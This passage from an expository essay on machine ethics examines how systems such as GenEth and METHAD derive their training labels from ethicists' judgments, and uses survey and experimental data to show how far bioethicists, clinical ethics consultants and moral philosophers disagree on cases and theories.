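| Outside ethicist B | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Outside ethicist C | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| Outside ethicist D | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| All five | 123 of 140 | 88% |
| The four outsiders | 95 of 112 | 85% |

All five ethicists agreed with GenEth in 17 of the 28 dilemmas, and in the other 11, one or two of them disagreed with it. Anderson and Anderson concluded that "the majority agreement in all 28 dilemmas shows a consensus among these ethicists". Majority agreement is a weak standard for consensus, because five people choosing between two actions always produce a majority for one of them. The test did find that the majority sided with GenEth every time.

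In six dilemmas, the majority depends on the project's own ethicist. There were 17 dissenting answers across the 11 dilemmas that divided the ethicists, and never more than two in any one dilemma, so five must have split four to one and six must have split three to two. The project's ethicist agreed with GenEth throughout, which puts her in the majority in all six of the close ones. The four ethicists from outside the project were unanimous in 17 dilemmas, split three to one in five, and tied in those six.

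An 85% match with outside ethicists is still respectable, since someone choosing at random between two actions would match about half the time. But the figure mixes two kinds of evidence. GenEth reproduces every training label, so an outsider's answer to a training question shows only whether she agrees with the label. Only the 11 new questions tested whether the principle extends to other cases.

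The ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx dealt with. Anderson and Anderson reply that a system is less likely to operate in such a sensitive area, and they are encouraged by the clearer agreement in the other three areas. Their reply is reasonable for reminders and driving, but the result is less encouraging for hospitals, because Meier and his colleagues regard a competent patient's informed refusal as one of the less controversial dilemmas there.

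They also believe that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would improve the match. It probably would, and some of the dissent may have come from misreading. But rewording would also direct the ethicists' attention to the features GenEth uses, and they might disagree about those features.

The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, so on their view the definition of agreement determines which decisions a machine may make. GenEth should not have decided 11 of the 28 dilemmas if agreement requires all five ethicists to concur, but it could have decided all 28 if a majority is enough.

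Other researchers have noticed that the people who build the system also create its test. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes the test as "self-made", and *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) points out that medical ethicists gave GenEth their decisions on "manually generated" scenarios. Whoever writes the scenarios has a good deal of control over how much ethicists agree on them. But the field has few other ways to evaluate ethical machines. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), dilemmas are the most popular method and will remain so until someone proposes an objective alternative. In 2025, *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* still included the Ethical Turing Test in its short review of ways to validate such machines.

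### Where METHAD's labels came from

Meier and colleagues considered three sources of labels for METHAD. They rejected court judgments because courts consider factors irrelevant to medical ethics and because law and ethics can differ. They rejected surveys of the public because a clinical case contains too much detail for a broad survey. They settled on cases of the kind that come before clinical ethics committees. METHAD was meant to reproduce what such committees typically recommend, although Meier and colleagues did not regard the committees' decisions as objectively right.

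To limit regional influences, the researchers avoided their own university hospital's records and used seven collections published between 1989 and 2017, including *100 Cases in Clinical Ethics and Law* and *The Cambridge Medical Ethics Workbook*. Where a collection suggested no solution, the institute's ethics team specified the decision that committees would most likely make.

METHAD's labels are therefore a mixture of textbook answers and forecasts. Neither procedure requires removing contested cases, so METHAD was not strictly selected for agreement. Someone who knows committees well may correctly forecast the decision of a divided one, but the label would not show that, for example, four of its nine members disagreed.

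The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich, which funded the work, describes the cases differently. On its project page, *METHAD*, it says they come from situations "where there exists a common understanding about the permissible resolutions". That criterion would exclude many contested cases. It also concerns what is permissible, whereas METHAD recommends for or against a treatment. If everyone agrees that a family and its doctors are free either to continue or to stop a treatment, that agreement does not determine which recommendation to label as correct.

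METHAD's labels run from 0 to 1, so they could in principle record disagreement as well as a verdict. On the team's scale, 0.6 is a mild recommendation to treat. But the same number could describe ten ethicists who all lean slightly towards treatment or ten who split six to four. METHAD would learn the same thing from both groups, even though only the first agrees. Anderson and Anderson raised the related possibility of attaching a degree of certainty to each part of a GenEth principle, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind its training cases. That would preserve some of the information about disagreement that a verdict alone omits.

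Lack of agreement is also why Meier and colleagues left out justice. There is no consensus on which theory should govern the distribution of medical resources. Egalitarians stress equal access, utilitarians total well-being, libertarians free choice, and communitarians the welfare of the group. Countries also differ in practice, as their rules for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The team did not want to build one country's answer into METHAD, so it does not help users decide whether a treatment costs too much.

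### How the size of the panel changes the result

Unanimity sounds strict, but how strict it is depends on how many people have to agree. Suppose a share p of all ethicists would give one verdict on a case and the rest would give the other. A builder picks n ethicists at random, and each answers without hearing the others. The probability that all n give the same verdict is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that all the ethicists on a panel give the first verdict, and the second is the chance that they all give the other one. The table shows how often panels of different sizes would be unanimous.

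| Share of ethicists favouring one verdict | 1 ethicist | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 100% | 52% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 60% | 100% | 28% | 9% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

A project with only one ethicist will never find a contested case unless she looks for it. A panel of five that must be unanimous does better but still makes mistakes. It passes a case as agreed a third of the time when a fifth of all ethicists would dissent, and it rejects a case almost a quarter of the time when only one in twenty would.

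If a builder has 300 candidate cases, 100 from each row of the table, a panel of five would be unanimous on about 119 of them. In 42 of those 119, or 35%, at least a fifth of ethicists would dissent. A panel of ten would cut that share to 16%, but it would leave only about 71 agreed cases to train on, and agreed cases are already scarce.

Labelling cases by majority vote keeps every case, but it can produce a label that does not match what most ethicists think. If 60% of ethicists favour one verdict, a majority of a five-person panel will favour the other about a third of the time. The six three-to-two splits in the Ethical Turing Test are therefore poor evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks. The 17 unanimous dilemmas are better evidence, though a sixth ethicist could have reduced that number but not raised it.

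### Who is on the panel

The calculation assumes that the builder draws ethicists at random. But builders are more likely to ask people they know, and people who trained together or work in the same department tend to agree more than strangers do. If five ethicists always think alike, the builder learns no more from asking all five than from asking one.

Hospitals have the same problem. Clinicians facing a hard decision have traditionally turned to respected colleagues, a practice known as the "three wise men" approach. *Acute clinical ethics consultation* criticises it for leaving out non-clinical views, tending to reinforce the values of the clinician who asks, and treating questions of value as questions of technical expertise. A machine ethics project that recruits its ethicists from a neighbouring department could face the first two criticisms. Anderson and Anderson do not explain how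 they chose the four outsiders for their test.

The third complaint applies to any panel of experts. In their 2007 article *Machine Ethics*, the Andersons answer that everyone makes ethical decisions but not everyone is an expert in ethics, a field that "requires much study and experience". A Great Bend Tribune profile, *Will your family robot share your family's values*, contrasts their view with the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that asks the public online what a self-driving car should do when a fatal accident is unavoidable. The Andersons reject popular consensus as a source of moral standards. Meier and his colleagues also chose not to use public surveys, but for the practical reason that a survey cannot convey a whole clinical case.

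Other researchers have chosen different judges. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023) compared ethical advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah with advice from the language model GPT-4, using a panel of experts made up of academics and clergy. In another experiment inspired by Turing, described in PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, the judges were 286 American adults selected to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They compared ten pairs of moral explanations, with one in each pair by a person and the other by GPT-4.

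The choice of panel could change the label even in the case of the woman who refuses a blood transfusion. Philosophers can take the description as given, and may well all accept her refusal if she is described as lucid and aware of the risk. Clergy may know how her church treats members who accept a transfusion, and so how free her choice is likely to be. Clinical ethics consultants might decline to answer until one of them had spoken to her alone.

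## How far clinical ethics consultants and bioethicists disagree

### The same patient, different recommendations

The most direct way to measure disagreement among ethicists is to give many of them the same case and compare what they recommend. In a study published in 1993, researchers did this with attendees at an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, an American group. They asked about a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Such patients are awake at times but show no awareness of anything, and doctors can often keep them alive for years. The survey had 154 respondents, a response rate of 77%. Of these, 81% sat on an ethics committee and 62% worked as ethics consultants.

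The questionnaire described seven versions of the case, which differed in what the family wanted and in the patient's advance directive (the instructions she had left for a time when she could no longer decide). In the version where the directive and the family both asked for life-prolonging treatment to stop, 93% of respondents recommended stopping all of it. Recommendations for the other six versions varied considerably.

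Even the version they agreed on would often fail a test that required unanimity. If 93% of all consultants would stop treatment, five chosen at random would be unanimous about 70% of the time, and ten slightly less than half the time.

The respondents gave great weight to the patient's wishes, but none of them followed the directive in every version. They also considered the family's wishes, the use of scarce resources and the law. Their answers partly reflected whether they would want to be kept alive in that state, which complicates using the answers as labels, because a consultant's own preference is not a fact about the patient. The researchers could not say who had answered correctly, because most of the professional guidelines they looked at were too equivocal to judge the answers by.

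These figures describe consultants from more than thirty years ago, before much of the present guidance existed. Fox, Daskal and Stocking (2007) published a follow-up study, *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state*.

Committees can reach different decisions on the same application, although they might be expected to agree more than individuals do because discussion can correct one member's oversight. *Consistency in decision making by research ethics committees* is a 2006 comparison of three British committees from the same health authority, working under the same national rules. Such committees decide whether proposed studies on people may go ahead, and do not advise on patients. Each committee independently reviewed the same 18 applications. Their decisions were consistent on 11 and differed on seven. The researchers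 picked the applications deliberately, so these figures do not show how often committees differ over ordinary ones.

In a similar experiment, researchers sent every clinical ethics committee in Norway a written dilemma about a patient near the end of life, and asked them to treat it as a real case and report on their discussion. Most committees worked through it systematically, and all stressed good communication with the next of kin, but they came to different conclusions. They differed in how they interpreted the medical facts and dealt with the possibility that the patient was suffering, and some did not know the law well enough.

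A program like GenEth would have trouble detecting this disagreement. Suppose one committee thinks the patient is in pain and recommends stopping treatment, while another thinks he feels nothing and recommends continuing. The first would give continued treatment a bad score for harm, and the second would give it a 0. GenEth checks for contradictions only between cases with the same scores, so it would store these as two different cases and could find one principle that fits both verdicts. The committees may well agree on how much suffering should count and still give opposite advice about the same patient.

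*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) presents a set of 50 clinical cases for testing which values language models favour. To check the set, eight physicians marked whether each choice in the cases promoted a given value, violated it or was neutral. At least two physicians marked each case, without seeing each other's marks or the original ones. On average, two physicians gave the same mark 59% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53.

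Most of the differences (83%) were mild, with one physician marking a value as neutral where another thought the choice promoted or violated it. The other 17% were direct conflicts, which made up roughly 7% of all comparisons. But even a mild difference can reverse a recommendation from GenEth, which works in whole numbers. One of the bounds it learned about medication requires a benefit differential of at least 3, so changing a score by one point can decide whether a case meets it. Ethicists might agree more often than these physicians did, but the physicians had helped to build or approve the set of cases, so they knew the scheme better than most people would.

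### What bioethicists think about the main issues

Researchers have more evidence about bioethicists' general views than about their verdicts on particular patients. The largest source is the Views in Bioethics Survey, which Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024) report in *Bioethicists Today*. They invited 1,713 people who had presented at the annual conference of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) in 2021 or 2022, or who belonged to an American training programme in bioethics, and 824 (48%) replied.

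The table gives the share of respondents who considered each practice ethically permissible. The last column uses the earlier calculation about panels to show how often five respondents picked at random would all give the same answer. It counts everyone who did not say "permissible" as saying the opposite. Some of them may have been unsure, so the true figures would be the same or lower.

| Practice | Permissible | Five people unanimous, at most |
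|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 87% | 50% |
| Selecting embryos to avoid a somewhat painful medical condition | 82% | 37% |
| Trading off human welfare against animal welfare | 70% | 17% |
| Helping patients to end their own lives at their request | 59% | 8% |
| Selecting embryos for non-medical traits such as eye colour | 22% | 29% |
| Paying people for organs such as kidneys | 15% | 44% |

Most bioethicists take the same side on most of these issues, including payment for organs, which most oppose. Assisted dying is the exception, and Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, also lists payment for blood among the more divisive questions. But even where a large majority agrees, enough dissent that a builder who required five ethicists to concur would reject even the question about abortion half the time.

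The two questions about embryos most resemble a pair of training cases, because the act is the same and only the reason for it changes. Selecting embryos to avoid a painful condition was accepted by 82% of respondents, and selecting for eye colour by only 22%, so at least 60% must have accepted the first and rejected the second. Most respondents therefore draw a line somewhere between the two, but their answers do not show on which side of it they would put a condition that is merely inconvenient.

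The same 824 people also answered questions about research on human subjects, including trials that deliberately infect volunteers, research without explicit consent, and payment for taking part. According to *Bioethicists' Perspectives on Ethical Research*, they broadly opposed publishing instructions for making viruses capable of causing a pandemic. They were divided over whether to restrict pregnant adults' participation in research, and over whether researchers in a low-income country may give participants the local standard of care, which can be well below what patients in a rich country would get.

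In a second survey, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) contacted a different group, the corresponding authors for articles published in nine bioethics journals in 2021 and the editors and board members of those journals and ten others. Two hundred scholars, probably including many from outside the United States, answered questions on 60 issues often discussed in bioethics journals. Räsänen and his colleagues compared the results with those of Pierson and her colleagues in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*.

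The scholars agreed on many questions but were more divided on others. More than 80% thought that people have a moral duty to be vaccinated, that the United States should adopt universal healthcare and that governments should decriminalise marijuana. Similar majorities rejected the death penalty (85.5%) and the claim that female circumcision is sometimes permissible (86.5%).

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Neither |
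|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion is ethically permissible | 77.5% | 20.5% | 2% |
| Using any animals in biomedical research is wrong | 13.5% | 78.5% | 8% |
| Disability is a mere difference, not a medical condition | 26.5% | 61.5% | 12% |
| Using great apes in biomedical research is permissible | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| Trans women are real women, and trans men are real men | 40.5% | 31.5% | 28% |
| Trans women should be allowed to compete in women's sports | 28% | 44% | 28% |
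| Children with gender dysphoria should have access to puberty blockers | 35% | 33.5% | 31.5% |

The three statements about transgender people split the scholars most. On each, more than a quarter said they could not say or did not know the issue well enough. This matters for deciding whether a case is contested, because only disagreement among *informed* ethicists counts. But ignorance does not explain the split on puberty blockers. Among those who had a view, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

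Survey results can also depend heavily on the sample and the question. In Pierson's survey, 59% of respondents accepted that clinicians may help patients to end their own lives, while 73.5% of the scholars in the second survey accepted voluntary active euthanasia, in which the doctor brings about the death. Many people regard euthanasia as the more serious step, so the second figure would probably be lower if the two groups held the same views. Apparently the groups differ, or the wording led them to imagine different patients.

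### Where agreement is strongest

Both surveys found very strong agreement about patients who refuse treatment. Respondents to the American survey came closest to consensus on the view that it is wrong for a clinician to provide life-saving care to an adult who has decision-making capacity and has refused it. In the other survey, 95% of scholars agreed that patients should be free to refuse treatment that would benefit them.

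The woman with the bleeding ulcer is such a patient. If the doctor is satisfied that she understands her situation, ethicists agree about her case about as much as they agree about any in medicine, and any system that learns from them should get it right. The principle that MedEthEx learned gets it right. METHAD at first leaned too far towards treating patients like her, so on this question METHAD, which was trained on a general mix of casebook cases, was further from professional opinion than MedEthEx, which was trained on four chosen examples.

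Refused treatment was also the area in which the outside ethicists disagreed most with GenEth. This is compatible with the survey results, because the survey questions left out what makes such cases hard. The American question stipulated that the patient had capacity and had refused. GenEth's dilemma was whether to accept a refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Someone who firmly believes in the right to refuse can still think that one more conversation would do no harm. If the woman were feverish, two consultants who both accept that right could disagree about whether she had the capacity to exercise it.

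Kelly Turner, a doctoral student in health care ethics at Saint Louis University, told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that ethicists also generally agree that parents may not refuse treatment their sick child urgently needs to survive. Neither this point of agreement nor the previous one settles what a doctor should do when a sixteen-year-old refuses blood for herself. She is legally a child in many countries, but she may understand the risk as well as any adult.

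### What predicts an ethicist's answer

Religious belief is the clearest predictor of respondents' views in the two surveys. The table shows what share of theists and atheists rejected each practice in the survey by Räsänen and colleagues.

| Practice rejected | Theists | Atheists |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 60.5% | 10% |
| Voluntary active euthanasia | 75% | 3.7% |

The American results follow the same pattern. The less religious respondents overwhelmingly accepted abortion, while fewer than half of the very religious did. Bioethicists who were more religious were also more likely to reject assisted dying.

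A builder could therefore get different labels from equally expert panels. Five atheists picked at random from the second survey could all judge euthanasia permissible up to 83% of the time. Five theists would all reject it about 24% of the time and would almost never all accept it.

Pierson and colleagues also found that respondents' normative commitments, or general views about what makes actions right or outcomes good, predicted their answers on particular issues. In the results on research ethics, views on specific questions also varied with gender and disciplinary background. A bioethicist trained in law may bring different habits of argument to a proposal than one trained in philosophy.

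Bioethicists do not seem merely to repeat what their religion or theory tells them, since one in ten atheists rejected abortion and a quarter or fewer of the theists accepted euthanasia. A person may also adopt a general theory because it fits what she already thinks about cases. But the pattern makes it less likely that bioethicists' disagreements are mostly mistakes that more care or a better description of the case would remove. Two people who disagree about whether God forbids an act can read the same description with equal care and still reach different verdicts.

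Ethics consultants do not rely on the same literature. Turner and two colleagues asked 95 consultants and educators which references they used in their work. Kusterbeck reports that the respondents named 451 different books, articles, laws and policies, and that 315 of these (70%) were each named by only one person.

Much of this variety is harmless. On the standards for deciding on behalf of a patient who cannot, for example, respondents cited different textbooks that make the same point. But the references reflected real disagreement about potentially inappropriate treatment, which is treatment that a patient or family wants but the doctors think should not be given. Two of the most frequently cited references in the study define such treatment differently. They are a 2015 statement from five medical societies, including the Society of Critical Care Medicine, and a 2016 statement from that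 society's ethics committee. Two consultants could disagree about whether to withdraw life support and each cite one of these statements in support.

This may help explain METHAD's poor results on futile treatment. If the casebooks behind its labels used different ideas of what counts as futile, two similar cases could have had opposite labels, and no set of weights would have fitted both. But there were only nine such cases, so the poor results could equally be due to chance.

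Turner gave normothermic regional perfusion as another example of an issue that divides the field. In this technique, surgeons restart blood flow to the organs of a donor who has died because her heart stopped. Prominent scholars and institutions support it, and others oppose it. Turner does not regard conflicting recommendations as a failing if consultants are open about why they disagree.

### From survey answers to verdicts

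The percentages don't show what share of ethicists would give a particular label to a case. The question about assisted dying asked whether clinicians may help patients to end their own lives "if they request this", but did not mention an illness, a prognosis or any safeguard. *At the Table or On the Menu*, a commentary critical of assisted dying from CMDA, an association of Christian doctors, points out that people may accept it only in special circumstances and under guidelines. Someone who answered yes might have pictured a patient dying in pain, and might refuse a healthy man of thirty. Some who answered no might also accept it in some cases.

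GenEth also needs judgments about which action is preferable, which differ from judgments about what is permissible. In the second survey, 73.5% of the scholars accepted voluntary euthanasia, and 81% thought that medical staff should have the right to refuse to take part in it or in assisted suicide. At least 54.5% must therefore hold both views. They may think a doctor is entitled either to agree to a patient's request or to decline it, and so may have no answer when a training case requires them to say which action is preferable.

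People can misreport their views when none of the options suits them. The American survey asked at which age it is most important to prevent a death, and a majority reportedly answered that age makes no difference. One of the survey's authors has suggested that some of them could not choose between, say, a baby and a ten-year-old, and used "equally important" to mean "unsure". If a builder used such answers as labels, the system would learn that age doesn't matter, even if some respondents meant only that they did not know how much it matters.

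People who share a general view may still disagree about a case. The consultants in the 1993 study all gave weight to what the patient had written, and would probably have agreed that doctors should respect advance directives, but they made different recommendations when the family wanted something else. People who disagree about a general question may also agree about a patient. Two bioethicists on opposite sides of the debate about assisted dying would presumably both refuse to help someone whose request came from a treatable depression.

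The choice of questions also limits how well the surveys can test the Andersons' belief that ethicists agree more than they appear to. Räsänen and his colleagues chose issues that are often discussed in bioethics journals, and bioethicists have little reason to write about what everyone accepts. The results may therefore exaggerate disagreement in medicine as a whole. Even on these much-debated issues, more than four in five scholars agreed about several, which supports the Andersons. The vignettes about the vegetative patient are evidence against them, because they were variations on a situation that hospitals regularly face, and agreement disappeared when the researchers changed what the patient had asked for or what the family wanted.

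The samples are also narrow. Schonfeld (2024), writing as ASBH president in *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey*, was not surprised that the society's members think alike, because some complain every year that its conference covers the same old things. But the survey required people to spend at least a fifth of their time on bioethics, which left out hospital staff who do ethics work alongside another job or in their own time. By one estimate, as many as 32,000 people do such work in American hospitals, while the society has well over 2,000 members. The excluded staff may have more varied views than academics, and views closer to the public's, though Schonfeld admits that they may not. Schonfeld also says that the analysis represents 515 respondents, rather than the 824 given in the published abstract.

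Evidence from outside the United States and Europe is thin. Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, gave one case about a patient with Alzheimer's disease to four experts, a physician and an ethicist from each of two countries, the United States and Japan. All four wanted to bring the people involved to a consensus, and the consultants from both countries seemed to favour helping them find their own solution. But the experts differed in how they assessed the case and what they recommended. Four people are too few to distinguish national differences from personal ones.

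Consultants' verdicts in particular can reflect the law and hospital policy as well as moral judgement. Legal constraints influenced the recommendations in the 1993 study. In Turner's study, laws were the third-largest category of reference, after bioethics literature and the statements of professional societies, and some respondents cited their own hospital's rules on resuscitation or on treatment that would not help. A consultant in one American state may advise doctors to follow a patient's wife rather than his brother because the law there puts her first. Meier and his colleagues kept court judgments out of METHAD's labels, but if consultants' recommendations already take the law into account, the labels will still partly reflect it. Consultants may therefore disagree simply because they work under different laws, or agree because they are following the same law against their own moral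 judgement.

Some consultants prefer not to give a verdict. Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021), in *Is there a need for a clear advice?*, studied more than ten years of consultations at a German university hospital where consultants can choose whether to make a recommendation. When a questionnaire asks such a consultant what she would recommend, she might give an answer she would never have given on the ward, where she could have helped the family and the doctors understand each other instead.

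Those conversations often end in agreement. *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology* reports on 27 consultations, and in 21 of them everyone involved agreed on the recommendation. Thirteen of these recommended carrying out or continuing treatment, sometimes with a time limit, seven recommended limiting it, and one set out what to do under different prognoses. This rate of agreement is higher than the vignettes would suggest, but it measures agreement among the doctors, relatives and others concerned with one patient, after they had talked. Each case had only one consultation, so the figures cannot show whether a different consultant would have brought the same people to the same decision.

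## How far moral philosophers disagree

Moral philosophers usually stipulate the facts of a case, so their disagreements are more likely than consultants' to be about what matters morally and how much.

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the best evidence on how far moral philosophers disagree, the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, of whom 6,112 worked in six mainly English-speaking countries and the rest published in English. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Everyone got the same 40 main questions, and about 1,100 people saw each of 60 additional questions. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, and the published percentages count both.

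### Theories

No theory of what makes acts right has a majority. Virtue ethics, which judges acts by what a person of good character would do, attracted 37% of respondents. Deontology, which holds that duties have a force that does not come from good results, attracted 32%, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, attracted 31%. Fifteen percent endorsed more than one theory. A follower of Ross had no option that clearly fit, but could choose deontology or write in "pluralism", which 31 people did.

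Philosophers agree more about whether moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. Moral realism, the view that they do, had 62% support, and anti-realism had 26%.

The question of whether morality rests on general principles matters more for machine ethics. Moral generalists, who think it does, made up 55%, and particularists made up 34%. Particularists typically hold that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. If they are right, there may be no principle of the kind GenEth searches for, however many agreed cases an ethicist enters.

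### Cases

The survey included two famous imaginary cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can save them by turning it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, someone can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The table compares answers to these two cases with answers to four practical questions. The last two columns leave out respondents who took neither side, for example because they were undecided or thought the question unclear.

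| Question | Most common answer | Share of all answers | Share of those who took a side | Five people unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible | 82% | 86% | 48% |
| Switch case | Switch | 63% | 83% | 39% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible | 75% | 81% | 35% |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible | 64% | 77% | 27% |
| Footbridge case | Don't push | 56% | 72% | 19% |
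| Eating meat | Permissible | 48% | 52% | 6% |

Men responded to the survey at higher rates than women, and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology at higher rates than other philosophers. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for gender and field, few results changed by more than three percentage points, though support for switching fell by about three.

### A commission that agreed without knowing why

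In the 1970s the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked for the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. The National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse* cites his report that the eleven commissioners usually agreed, even on quite detailed recommendations, but did not agree on the principles or arguments behind them.

Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, built a theory on this experience in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They argued that moral understanding lies mainly in recognising paradigm cases, such as clear examples of cruelty or kindness, which even a small child "knows at a glance". People then judge harder cases by comparing them with the paradigms. This is nearly the reverse of Ross's view that only general principles are certain. If they are right, agreed cases are the firmest moral knowledge there is, which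 is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a machine on them.

The commission is weaker evidence than it first appears. Its members talked to one another for years and had a duty to produce recommendations, whereas ethicists who label training cases may answer separately and have no reason to compromise. The commissioners also made rules for research, which differ from verdicts on single patients. Their Belmont Report eventually set out the principles behind their recommendations. Beauchamp, who defends an approach based on principles, writes that the commission had struggled with the principles since 1974. Agreeing on principles apparently took more work than agreeing on recommendations, but it was possible.

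The PhilPapers results are a larger test, and they partly support Jonsen and Toulmin. Philosophers agree far more about the switch case than about the theories that are supposed to explain it. Five philosophers picked at random from those who chose a single theory would all have chosen the same one 1.4% of the time. For those who took a side on the switch case, the figure is 39%.

Consequentialists were still more likely than others to say that one ought to push the man off the bridge, with a correlation of 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But many consequentialists did not follow their theory in this case. The survey had 532 of them and only 382 people who would push, so at least 150 consequentialists did not choose pushing. The relationship between belief in God and views on abortion was stronger. Theists were less likely to accept abortion, with a correlation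 of −0.65. The surveys of bioethicists also found a strong relationship between religion and views on abortion.

Philosophers also disagree about some practical questions. Those who took a side on eating meat split almost evenly, although most of them make a decision about it every day. Jonsen and Toulmin could reply that the survey question was about a whole practice, and that meat-eating was never a paradigm case. That seems fair, but it limits their claim to cases that were already clear.

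### Specialists in ethics

A builder would presumably ask specialists in ethics rather than philosophers in general, and the two groups give somewhat different answers. The table again leaves out people who took neither side.

| View | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| One ought to switch | 88% | 82% |
| One ought not to push | 76% | 71% |
| Morality rests on general principles | 76% | 59% |
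| Human genetic engineering is permissible | 83% | 76% |
| Eating meat is permissible | 41% | 55% |

The first three rows compare specialists in normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right, with everyone else, and the last two compare specialists in applied ethics with everyone else. The specialists agree slightly more on the trolley cases. A panel of five specialists in normative ethics would be unanimous about the switch case 52% of the time, compared with 37% for a panel of five non-specialists.

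The majority view on eating meat differs between applied ethicists and other philosophers. An engineer who labelled the question by majority vote would probably get "impermissible" from applied ethicists and "permissible" from the others.

Bourget and Chalmers point out that people's views can influence what they specialise in, which is a reason to be cautious about trusting specialists, even though they have read more of the arguments. In the philosophy of religion, 78% of specialists are theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and many of the specialists probably believed in God before they chose the field. Similarly, some applied ethicists may have gone into the subject because they already objected to eating animals.

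### What changed between 2009 and 2020

Bourget and Chalmers had asked 30 of the same questions in a 2009 survey, and few answers changed much. In comparable departments, exclusive support rose from 56% to 60% for moral realism, fell from 26% to 23% for deontology and from 24% to 21% for consequentialism, and stayed at 18% for virtue ethics. These figures are lower than the 2020 figures given earlier because they exclude people who endorsed more than one view and count those who skipped the question in the total.

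Among people who answered both surveys, most views gained or lost less than two points relative to the alternatives. The biggest shift was on the switch case, where support for switching fell from 75% to 67% and support for leaving the trolley alone rose from 6% to 11%.

Some of these philosophers may have changed their minds, but the questionnaire had also changed. The 2009 survey did not include the footbridge case. In 2020, some respondents saw it before the switch case and others saw it after, and the order affected their answers. Among those who took a side, 89% said to switch if they saw the switch case first, and 78% if they had already seen the footbridge. (One table in the paper appears to have its column headings reversed, but the text and a second table make the direction clear.) In 2009, without the footbridge case, the figure in comparable departments was 90%. The samples differ,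 so the closeness of 89% and 90% could be a coincidence, but much of the apparent change since 2009 may come from the order of the two questions.

The order of the cases had a clear effect only among people who thought it wrong to push. Of these, 84% would switch if they saw the switch case first, but only 67% if they saw the footbridge case first. Nearly everyone who would push would also switch, whatever the order. Someone who has just refused to kill one man to save five may find it awkward to approve of doing so in the next case.

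### Order and wording

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman had found the same effect years earlier. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they presented scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The scenarios included trolley cases, cases that compare doing harm with allowing it, and cases of moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers of whom only one kills somebody. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the other groups.

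The order in which philosophers saw the cases also affected which principles they accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect. Among philosophers who saw the switch case before the footbridge case, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the footbridge case first. If philosophers adjust their principles to fit their latest verdicts, they cannot rely much on those principles to correct the verdicts.

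The philosophers might have answered carelessly, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to encourage more careful answers in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to reflect on every case and consider how they would respond to different versions or descriptions of it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the others did.

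Participants rated the switch case and either the footbridge case or a version of it in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor. The scale ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad. Across all participants, switching averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the order moved the average from slightly good to slightly bad.

Neither reflection nor philosophical training reduced the effect of case order. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The larger shift among ethicists could be due to chance, as there were only 99 of them, but the experiment provides no evidence that specialising in ethics makes people less susceptible to the effect.

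Wording had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disease expected to kill 800 people and chose between a programme that would save 200 and one that had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 but would otherwise save nobody. Others read the same options described by how many people would die, or a similar choice about a nuclear accident. In the first scenario they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by deaths, and 32% when they were described by lives saved. Non-philosophers showed a similar gap, with 83% and 43%.

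The psychologist David Mandel has argued that such answers might be reasonable. If people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 will die" as "at least 600", the safe programme is better under the first description than under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect on the second scenario people saw, but answers to that scenario moved closer to an even split. They also think experts would know the numbers were meant to be exact.

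One of the 2012 results did not replicate. In the second experiment, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when they saw the switch case first and 62% when they saw it second, a difference well within what chance would produce. Philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine may be fairly stable, unlike their verdicts on the switch case.

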